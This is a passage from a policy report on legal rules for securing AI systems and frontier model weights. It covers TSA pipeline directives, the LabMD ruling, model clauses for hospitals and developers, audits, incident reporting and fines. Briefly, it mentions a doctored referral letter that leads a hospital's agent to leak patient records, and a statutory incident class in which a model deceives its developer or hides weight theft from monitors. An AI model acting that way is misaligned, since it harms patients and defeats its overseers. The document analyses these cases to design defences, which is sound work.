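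TSA loosened some requirements in December 2021 and replaced the approach in July 2022. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) attributes the change to industry feedback that many earlier requirements were unworkable. The new version set four outcomes, according to TSA (2022): separate office networks from control systems, prevent unauthorised access, monitor for threats, and install security updates in good time according to risk.

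TSA calls this performance-based, but in Coglianese and Lazer's terms it is closer to a management-based rule. Each company writes a plan for achieving the outcomes, TSA approves it, and the company must carry it out. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) says that inspectors check each company against its own approved plan. Each year, the company must assess at least a third of the plan and a third of its critical systems, so that it covers everything in three years. The rule still names some specific measures but is more flexible about them. For example, companies must use multifactor logins or other controls that reduce the risk by a comparable amount.

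This flexibility creates paperwork. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reports the agency's estimate that about 100 companies spend 80,231 hours a year on it, or about 800 hours each, which is roughly 20 weeks of work for one person. The figure includes some voluntary reviews, which TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* covers together with the directive. That much work would be a noticeable burden for a hospital group with three people in its IT department, though hardly for a frontier developer.

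### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a small American laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Somebody installed a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, and the program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, found LabMD's security unreasonable and in 2016 ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

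In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order that required LabMD to have a reasonable security programme. The court considered what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes some measure, x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would testify that it doesn't. Since the order didn't mention x, the trial judge would have no basis for choosing between them and could not find a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, and the judge would end up managing the company. Penalties could reach $41,484 for each violation or each day, so the appeals court thought a company was entitled to know in advance what it had to do.

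The court also described an order it thought would have been easy to enforce. If the FTC had complained only about the file-sharing program, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised software.

The court assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be illegal, and objected only to the vagueness of the order. Hartzog (2018), a law professor writing with a co-author, called the opinion narrow and "far from crippling". A legislature can still require reasonable security, as long as the regulator then identifies particular failures. If the hospital group left an inference server open, an order to put a login on every inference server would be specific enough, but an order to run a reasonable AI security programme would be too vague, like the order against LabMD. European courts don't have to follow an American ruling, but they could face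 the same disagreement between experts when they interpret "appropriate" in the AI Act.

### Whether such rules reduce break-ins

None of the figures on passwords or pipelines counts break-ins, so they can't show whether the rules made anyone safer. Measuring this for passwords would mean comparing how often attackers take over devices in countries with and without the ban, but manufacturers often sell the same model everywhere, which would make the comparison less reliable. TSA treats what pipeline companies report as sensitive information and restricts who may see it, so outsiders can't compare companies that had strong plans with those that had weak ones.

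The password ban should probably stop attacks that rely on a shared password. Its effect on break-ins as a whole is much less certain, since attackers can switch to other flaws. *IDIoT* (2017) also raises the concern that companies tend to do only what a minimum standard requires, because every additional feature costs money. For the exposed inference servers, meeting only the minimum would still be an improvement, because many operators don't do even that.

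### How change breaks a rule

If a law required developers to encrypt their weights with a particular algorithm, and researchers then found a mathematical weakness in it, developers would have to choose between breaking the law and relying on encryption they no longer trusted. The British password rule avoids this problem by referring to encryption methods that good industry practice accepts. But a law that requires only "strong encryption" recreates the LabMD problem of two experts disagreeing about what the rule requires, so somebody has to keep an official list of accepted methods.

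A fixed threshold gradually becomes less effective because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, for example, then two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10^25. The state laws that start at 10^26 would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as capable.

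Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments use computing power as a stand-in for risk because they often learn what a model can do only after training. The computing threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it catches only a few of the largest models. If it rises, more models with today's dangerous abilities escape the law, but if it stays fixed, the law covers more and more ordinary companies. Which is worse depends on whether the danger comes from a model being the most capable or from it passing a fixed level of ability. Being the most capable probably matters more for theft by a rival state, and passing a fixed level for helping an amateur build a weapon.

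A legal deadline for installing updates can be too short or too long. Updates sometimes cause failures themselves. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. No legal deadline caused that outage, but a law that gave every organisation 24 hours to install every patch would leave little time for testing and make such accidents more common. Wiz found that attackers often exploit a flaw as soon as the fix appears in public code, so a three-month deadline would leave systems open to attack.

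A deadline also needs a sensible starting point. Ollama did not label the fix for its memory flaw as a security fix, so a deadline counted from the release of a "security update" would not have started running when the fix came out.

### Ways to keep a rule current

A law can refer to an outside standard and leave the details to engineers. Britain treats manufacturers as complying with its password rule if they meet the relevant parts of a European standard. But the regulations specify the version of 19 June 2020, and a later version doesn't count until the government changes the law. Referring to "the latest version" would solve that, but it would let a private standards body change legal duties without any legislature reading the changes. Standards can also arrive late, which is the main reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

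Alternatively, the legislature can set the duty and let a regulator update the details. TSA issued three versions of its pipeline directive in a year, which a legislature could hardly have done. The agency used emergency powers that let it skip public consultation, and the first version suggests the risks of writing rules in a hurry. Frequent updates are also unpopular with those who must follow them. Nearly all the security chiefs in the Trellix survey worried about shifting AI regulation. A regulator could reduce both problems by consulting before routine changes, making them on one fixed date a year, and keeping its emergency power for cases like the sudden failure of an encryption algorithm.

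A review date forces somebody to look at a rule again. The British government must publish its first review of the password regulations by April 2029, five years after they took effect. That interval is reasonable for passwords but very long for AI. TSA's directives normally expire after a year. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) dates the next version of the pipeline directive to 3 May 2025, almost three months before its predecessor would have lapsed. An expiry date puts more pressure on an agency than a review does, but an agency that missed it would leave pipelines with no rule, and companies may put off expensive work if they expect the rule to lapse soon.

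A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it has taken certain listed steps. Britain's acceptance of outside standards is one example. The government changes these conditions partly through amendments, including one from 2025 that Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) identifies. The current text also accepts products with a valid security label from Japan or Singapore. Companies like safe harbours because they can find out in advance whether they are protected. The objection is that companies do nothing beyond the list, and that an outdated list protects companies with weak security. Britain partly addresses this by accepting a foreign label only until it expires. A legislature could also withhold protection from a company that knew about a serious flaw and didn't fix it.

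A rule can also impose stricter duties as a model's abilities increase. This targets the danger more directly than counting computing operations, and Anthropic's policy has worked this way since 2023. However, the developer usually runs the ability tests and would face extra costs if they showed a dangerous ability. The results also come late, because a finished model's weights can be stolen before anyone has tested it. Computing power therefore remains useful as an early trigger for basic protection, with ability tests determining when stricter measures begin.

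### Writing RAND's levels into law

Belfield suggests that the protections developers must have could become stricter and more codified over time, and gives RAND's five security levels as an example. The idea is attractive because each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. If a law required SL3, the public would know that attacks by criminal gangs and disgruntled employees should probably fail, which means more to most people than a list of controls.

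The word "probably" makes a level a judgement about how an attack would turn out, so a developer's expert and a regulator's expert could disagree about it just as they would about "reasonable". The experts RAND interviewed already disagreed about the measures above SL2. Gekker and colleagues list protocols for auditing AI companies and technical standards with measurable baselines among the work the field still has to do. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. If that was right, a law requiring SL3 immediately would have put every developer in breach, and regulators seldom enforce a rule that everybody breaks.

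A legislature could avoid most of this by requiring developers to plan for the attackers in SL3 and making specific measures the enforceable duty. Inspectors would check for measures that RAND places at SL2 and SL3, such as keeping weights only on servers and requiring more than one person's approval, and would not have to decide whether a developer had "reached" a level.

### A model rule for the hospital group

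This rule would apply to any organisation whose AI system can control equipment or access personal records. Its last two clauses would bind the companies that supply such organisations. The time limits are starting points that a regulator should be able to change.

1. *Every inference server and agent shall refuse requests from anyone who has not logged in.* An inspector can test this from outside in a minute. The clause names no product or type of password, so it will survive a change of technology, and unlike the British password rule it covers a server that has no login at all.

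2. *Each agent shall have its own account, which may open only records that the task requires and that the person making the request may see. A named employee shall approve every tool that can send data outside the organisation.* The clause limits what an attacker can reach when the model obeys a hidden instruction. An inspector can check it with a harmless version of the doctored referral letter. "Requires" leaves room for argument, but less than "reasonable" does, because the argument is about one task and one record.

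3. *Within three days of an announcement by the national cybersecurity agency that attackers are exploiting a flaw, the organisation shall install the fix or isolate the affected system. It shall fix other serious flaws within 30 days of their publication.* The option to isolate a system gives staff time to test a patch. The clock starts with a public announcement, so it doesn't depend on how a software maker labels its updates. Isolation is costly for a hospital that has come to rely on its agent, which is the reason for the clause on planning below.

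4. *The organisation shall keep a record of each request, the documents the agent read and the tools it used for at least six months.* The EU and China already use six months for other logs, and a fixed number is easy to check. Some intrusions go unnoticed for longer, but these logs contain patient information, so keeping them for years creates a risk of its own.

5. *The organisation shall write a plan for working without the agent and practise it every year.* Hospitals differ too much for the government to write this plan for them. A small clinic might need one page. The clause doesn't require a regulator to approve the plan, because thousands of organisations would have to submit one and TSA struggled with about a hundred companies.

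6. *A company that rents out AI chips shall check their firmware against the manufacturer's signed version before each new customer, and give the customer the result.* TSA makes a pipeline company solely responsible for security work that it hands to a contractor. That is fair when the company can supervise the contractor. The hospital group can't inspect the firmware of a rented server, so the duty belongs with the owner.

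7. *A company that supplies inference servers commercially shall deliver them closed to other machines until the operator sets up a login.* This reaches technicians who have never heard of the rule, as the Dutch experiment suggests it should. Volunteers who give software away would remain outside it. Extending the duty to them could discourage people from publishing free software, though it would also close more servers.

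### A model rule for the developer

1. *This rule applies to anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to the developer of any other model that the regulator lists because of its abilities. The regulator shall review the threshold every year and publish its reasons for each listing.* The number tells a company before training whether it has duties. The list catches efficient models that fall below the number. There is no minimum revenue, so the rule also covers young companies with few customers.

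2. *The developer shall keep unreleased weights only on servers it has listed, encrypt them in storage and in transit by a method on the regulator's current list, and have two authorised people approve each copy. "Unreleased" means that the public cannot download the weights.* These measures are specific enough for an ordinary inspection. The separate list lets the regulator remove a broken algorithm without new legislation. The definition covers older models that the developer sells access to, which the wording in Illinois leaves in doubt.

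3. *The developer shall submit a plan that names the attackers it is preparing for, including insiders and criminal groups, and shall carry out the plan once the regulator approves it.* The power to refuse approval is what the state laws lack. It requires skilled staff at the regulator, but there would be few plans to read. Belfield expects that governments could focus on the five to ten biggest companies worldwide.

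4. *Every year an independent team with an ordinary employee's access shall try to remove a dummy file the size of the weights. If it removes more than a tenth, the developer shall correct the weakness and repeat the test within 90 days.* The dummy file contains random numbers, so the test doesn't endanger the real weights. A tenth is slightly below the seventh that Brown and colleagues' compression would require, and the regulator should lower it if compression improves. Failing the test is not an offence, but failing to correct the weakness is. Otherwise developers would have a strong reason to hire gentle testers.

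5. *If tests show that a model has an ability on the regulator's list, the developer shall adopt the stricter measures listed for that ability before it trains a more capable model. The regulator may list only measures that developers can obtain.* The deadline gives the developer a commercial reason to act quickly. The last sentence keeps the law from demanding chips that nobody makes yet, or background checks that only a government can carry out. A developer might still avoid looking for dangerous abilities, so somebody outside the company should choose the tests.

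6. *The regulator may change the lists and numbers in this rule once a year after public consultation, or immediately for up to six months in an emergency. The legislature shall review the whole rule every two years, and it shall remain in force during the review.* Developers get a predictable date for most changes, and the regulator can still react at once if an encryption algorithm on its list fails. The rule doesn't expire automatically, because a delayed vote would leave the weights without legal protection.

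7. *A developer that has carried out its approved plan and the listed measures does not break this rule merely because a theft succeeds. This protection does not cover a serious weakness that the developer knew about and failed to address.* A foreign intelligence service may get through good defences, and a developer that expected punishment for every theft would be tempted to hide one. The exception stops an approved plan from becoming an excuse. It does give staff a reason not to write down the weaknesses they find, which the yearly test by outsiders partly offsets.

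## How compliance is checked and failures are punished

When a developer promises to have two people approve every copy of its weights, outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept the promise, forgot it, or never meant it. Gekker and colleagues write that regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether organisations follow existing AI security standards. A law that requires an audit therefore relies partly on unfinished methods.

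### Five ways to check

The table runs from the shallowest check to the deepest.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | How often to repeat it | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | What the company claims | Whether the claim is true | Yearly, and after major changes | Only what the company publishes |
| Certificate | An outside body found a working security programme | Anything outside the certificate's scope | For ISO 27001, every three years, with shorter yearly visits | Policies, interviews, some records |
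| Document audit | The company followed its own rules in the records examined | Whether those rules would stop an attacker | Yearly | Full security plans, access lists, copying logs |
| Test by hired attackers | A way in, if the team finds one | Ways in that the team missed | Yearly, and after major changes | Live weaknesses, sometimes sensitive files |
| Continuous or hardware-based proof | Particular controls or chips are in the approved state now | Anything the software or chip doesn't measure | Constantly | Possibly very little |

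Self-declaration costs almost nothing, so a government could require it of thousands of hospitals. It has some legal force if lying is an offence. In Illinois, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its own security plan, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A company chooses which parts of its business an ISO 27001 certificate covers, so the hospital group could hold a valid one that covers its offices but not the four rented servers.

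A document audit usually relies on samples. Suppose the developer's staff skipped the second approval for 2% of copies. An auditor who examines n copies at random has a 0.98^n chance of missing the problem, which is about 36% for 50 copies and 5% for 150. Software could check every entry in the log instead, but a spy who copied the weights without using the official tool would leave no entry, so the log could still show no violations.

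If hired attackers get in, the developer's security is inadequate, but if they fail, that shows only that this team couldn't get in with the time and money it had. Gekker and colleagues think teams run by governments could do better than commercial ones because they can use intelligence about real attackers. They also recommend exercises in which the attackers and the company's defenders work together and fix problems as they find them. These exercises are useful for improving security but are weaker proof of compliance, since the defenders know what is coming. Either kind of test produces a list of ways to break in, which the developer must protect almost as carefully as the weights.

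Software can run continuous checks, for example by confirming every day who has access to the weights. People can also run them, and Gekker and colleagues suggest as a model the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping at least two inspectors full-time at each operating reactor site.

Hardware-based proof relies on attestation, the chip's signed record of its firmware. A regulator could check the signature without seeing the weights, so attestation exposes less than the other deep checks. However, it can't rule out that someone copied the weights before they reached the chip. The regulator must also trust whoever manages the signing keys, usually the chip maker in current systems. The tamper-resistant module that Gekker and colleagues propose for weights is probably several years from production.

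The hospital group doesn't need most of this. A national agency could test hospitals' inference servers over the internet every week, because the tests would reveal only what an attacker could already discover.

### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may use the same one every year. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but a separate contract for security advice might not.

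Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". Safety expertise is different from security expertise, so a firm with excellent specialists in how models behave but nobody who has ever broken into a network might still argue that it qualifies.

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are sensible because a spy could use an auditor's notes, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The clause contains no explicit right to test the developer's systems.

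In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to carry out the plan. It lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report.

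Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the state may see less than the auditor did. The Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters apparently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* give the AI Office unredacted reports on each model, except where national security law requires redactions.

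The audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which deals with the developer's framework, its reports on new models and the truth of its statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer told the state about every incident.

Section 10 requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor also has to judge whether it did. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate, and could report full compliance with a weak one even if criminals could steal the model weights within days.

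A determined auditor might still be able to criticise weak security, because the framework has to describe how the developer incorporates standards and best practices, and the auditor has to assess internal controls in detail. But Section 10 sets no minimum level of protection, so the developer could reply that the auditor had gone beyond the scope of the audit. The legislature could fix this by also asking the auditor whether the measures would probably stop the attackers named in the plan. To answer, the auditor would need a technical test as well as documents.

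### Who could do the audits

The Act's conditions will probably leave few qualified auditors at first, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm suggests that companies experienced in cybersecurity audits or SOC 2 reports, which assess a service company's controls, could develop the expertise by 2028.

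Security specialists such as Irregular already do this kind of work, but Irregular also helped to write the research agenda that recommends more of it. Some overlap in roles is hard to avoid because so few people understand the subject. But a firm that designed a developer's defences has a reason not to find weaknesses in them, and a firm that helped to write a standard may favour the methods it sells.

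Financial auditing had a similar problem. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate, and created a board to oversee auditors. Gekker and colleagues want comparable safeguards for AI security, along with spot checks by government. The Illinois Act doesn't explicitly require any of these.

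Banning auditors from ever advising the developers they audit might leave some developers without a qualified auditor. Illinois could instead bar a firm from auditing any developer it had advised in the previous two years, and repeat a few audits itself. There are so few large frontier developers that repeating even one or two audits a year would cover a useful share of them.

### A theft in which nobody is hurt

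Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the developer's unreleased weights and uses them quietly. Illinois requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- *Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury".* The theft happened, but nobody was injured.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* This means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident in which a model does something dangerous. The model might help to make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The weights could be worth over $1 billion, and the Act counts intangible property, but here people carried out the theft and the model did nothing. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count either.
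- *Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.* A spy running a copy is arguably a loss of control, but again nobody was hurt.
- *A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.* This covers deception by the model, not by a spy. It might apply if the model had helped by hiding the transfer from the developer's monitors.

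The developer therefore wouldn't have to report the theft. A separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't require a report either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. If the foreign service later used the weights in a way that killed someone, the duty to report could begin then, perhaps years after a warning would have helped other developers.

California's definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has the same four parts. The state's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that includes thefts causing "damage to, or loss of, property", which makes it clearer that they protect employees whose job is to prevent such thefts. The rules protect an employee who tells the attorney general that the developer has broken the law, for example by ignoring its own security plan, but they don't require the company to report anything.

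The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses the four-part definition. The original version was broader. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including the compromise or release of weights. The quiet theft would probably have qualified, since a hostile state would have gained a copy without the developer's safeguards. The office that runs the law can still add reporting requirements by regulation. It could require reports of thefts, though a developer might object that the legislature has already decided which incidents count.

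The EU code requires signatories to report the exfiltration of model weights, meaning their removal from the developer's systems, within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. However, the code gives priority to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which depends on harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. A developer could argue that a quiet theft caused none of these. That argument looks weak, because the code explicitly names this kind of theft and losing the weights could count as serious harm to property.

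| Rule | Must the developer report the quiet theft? | Usual deadline for incidents it covers | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| New York | No, unless the state adds it by regulation | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| California | No | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| EU code | Probably, if the developer has signed | 5 days for theft of weights | Awareness, including reasonable suspicion |

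When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows, since investigators may take months to confirm what a skilled spy copied. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened.

Data protection law already requires reports when nobody has been injured. If the doctored referral letter made the hospital group's agent send 500 patients' records to a stranger, the group would normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator under the GDPR, or up to 60 days under HIPAA. A similar clause for weights could read: *A developer shall report within 72 hours any facts that give it reason to believe somebody has copied unreleased weights without permission, whether or not anyone has been harmed.*

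Developers may worry that an incident report will be used against them. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which should also make companies less reluctant to report.

### What a violation costs

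The table shows the maximum fines for two developers. The smaller one earns just over $500 million, because the state laws count a company as a large developer only if it earns more than that.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
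| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 53 minutes. The EU could fine that company up to $300 million, a hundred times the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. Some of the Irish and British interviewees said companies treat fines as an acceptable cost, and a large developer could treat the state fines the same way.

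The total could be much higher if a court counted each failure separately. If the developer skipped the second approval its framework requires for 200 copies of the weights, an Illinois court might count one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or 200 violations, with a maximum of $598 million. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the fines for not reporting them apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue could hide an incident in any of the three states without facing these fines, though other laws might still apply.

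New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. The final version lowered the fines and dropped the third-party audit in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. Even $30 million would have been only 0.3% of the larger developer's revenue.

Losing access to a market would probably worry a developer more. The European Commission can demand information, examine a model and order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The state laws don't give regulators comparable power to take a model off the market for weak security.

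### Who enforces the rules

In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Incident reports go to the emergency services office in California, and to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency in Illinois. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this office will enforce some provisions and the attorney general will enforce others.

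None of the three laws sets a minimum number of staff. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should make it easier to hire specialists, though the states will be competing for them with the companies they regulate. California's law has no such charge. The Criterion AI, citing a Reuters report from February 2026, describes California's attorney general as building a programme for AI oversight. At the time, the office was investigating xAI over non-consensual sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, a matter unrelated to the security of weights.

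No government appears to have announced a case about the security of model weights under these laws. New York and Illinois could not have brought one, because their laws take effect in 2027. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the Commission has only been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since August. It is too early to tell whether the absence of cases reflects good security, cautious regulators or a lack of information.

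### Whether audits improve security

Critics of audits argue that companies learn to produce the documents auditors want. Gekker and colleagues likewise warn that organisations may improve whatever an auditor measures without improving their defences. The interviewees who complained about ISO 27001 had seen something similar.

The payment card industry has required security checks for about two decades, and large merchants undergo a yearly assessment. The American retailer Target passed one in September 2013. Attackers began stealing its customers' card data that November and took about 40 million card numbers. The case shows that a company can pass an assessment and suffer a major theft within months, though one case can't show how well the system works overall.

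Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates break-ins, said in its 2015 report on payment card security that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is only weak evidence that the standard prevents breaches, because investigators who look for a fault after a break-in will usually find one. Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. If most companies fall out of compliance anyway, most victims will be non-compliant even if the standard doesn't prevent breaches.

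The second finding is more useful for writing a rule, because it suggests that passing a yearly audit reveals little about compliance in the months that follow. That is a reason for automatic checks between audits, at least for simple measures such as logins and access lists.

North American electricity companies face mandatory security standards, with audits and fines. In 2019 their reliability organisation, NERC, fined one group of companies $10 million for 127 violations. The fine was more than three times the Illinois maximum for a single violation. Enforcement on that scale can uncover many failures, but the group had evidently followed the standards poorly, and the case isn't evidence that the standards prevented any attacks.

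Audits are probably most useful for catching known measures that an organisation has neglected, such as cancelling a former employee's access. They are much weaker evidence that a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service. A paper audit may also do some harm if it convinces a board that the weights are safe or takes up the time of staff who should be protecting them.

Gekker and colleagues want researchers to study whether different assessors reach the same conclusions, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. The state laws will provide little of the data this research needs. California must start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by 2029, but the summaries will be anonymous, so nobody outside government could match them with audit results. They would also omit quiet thefts of weights unless developers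 reported them voluntarily.
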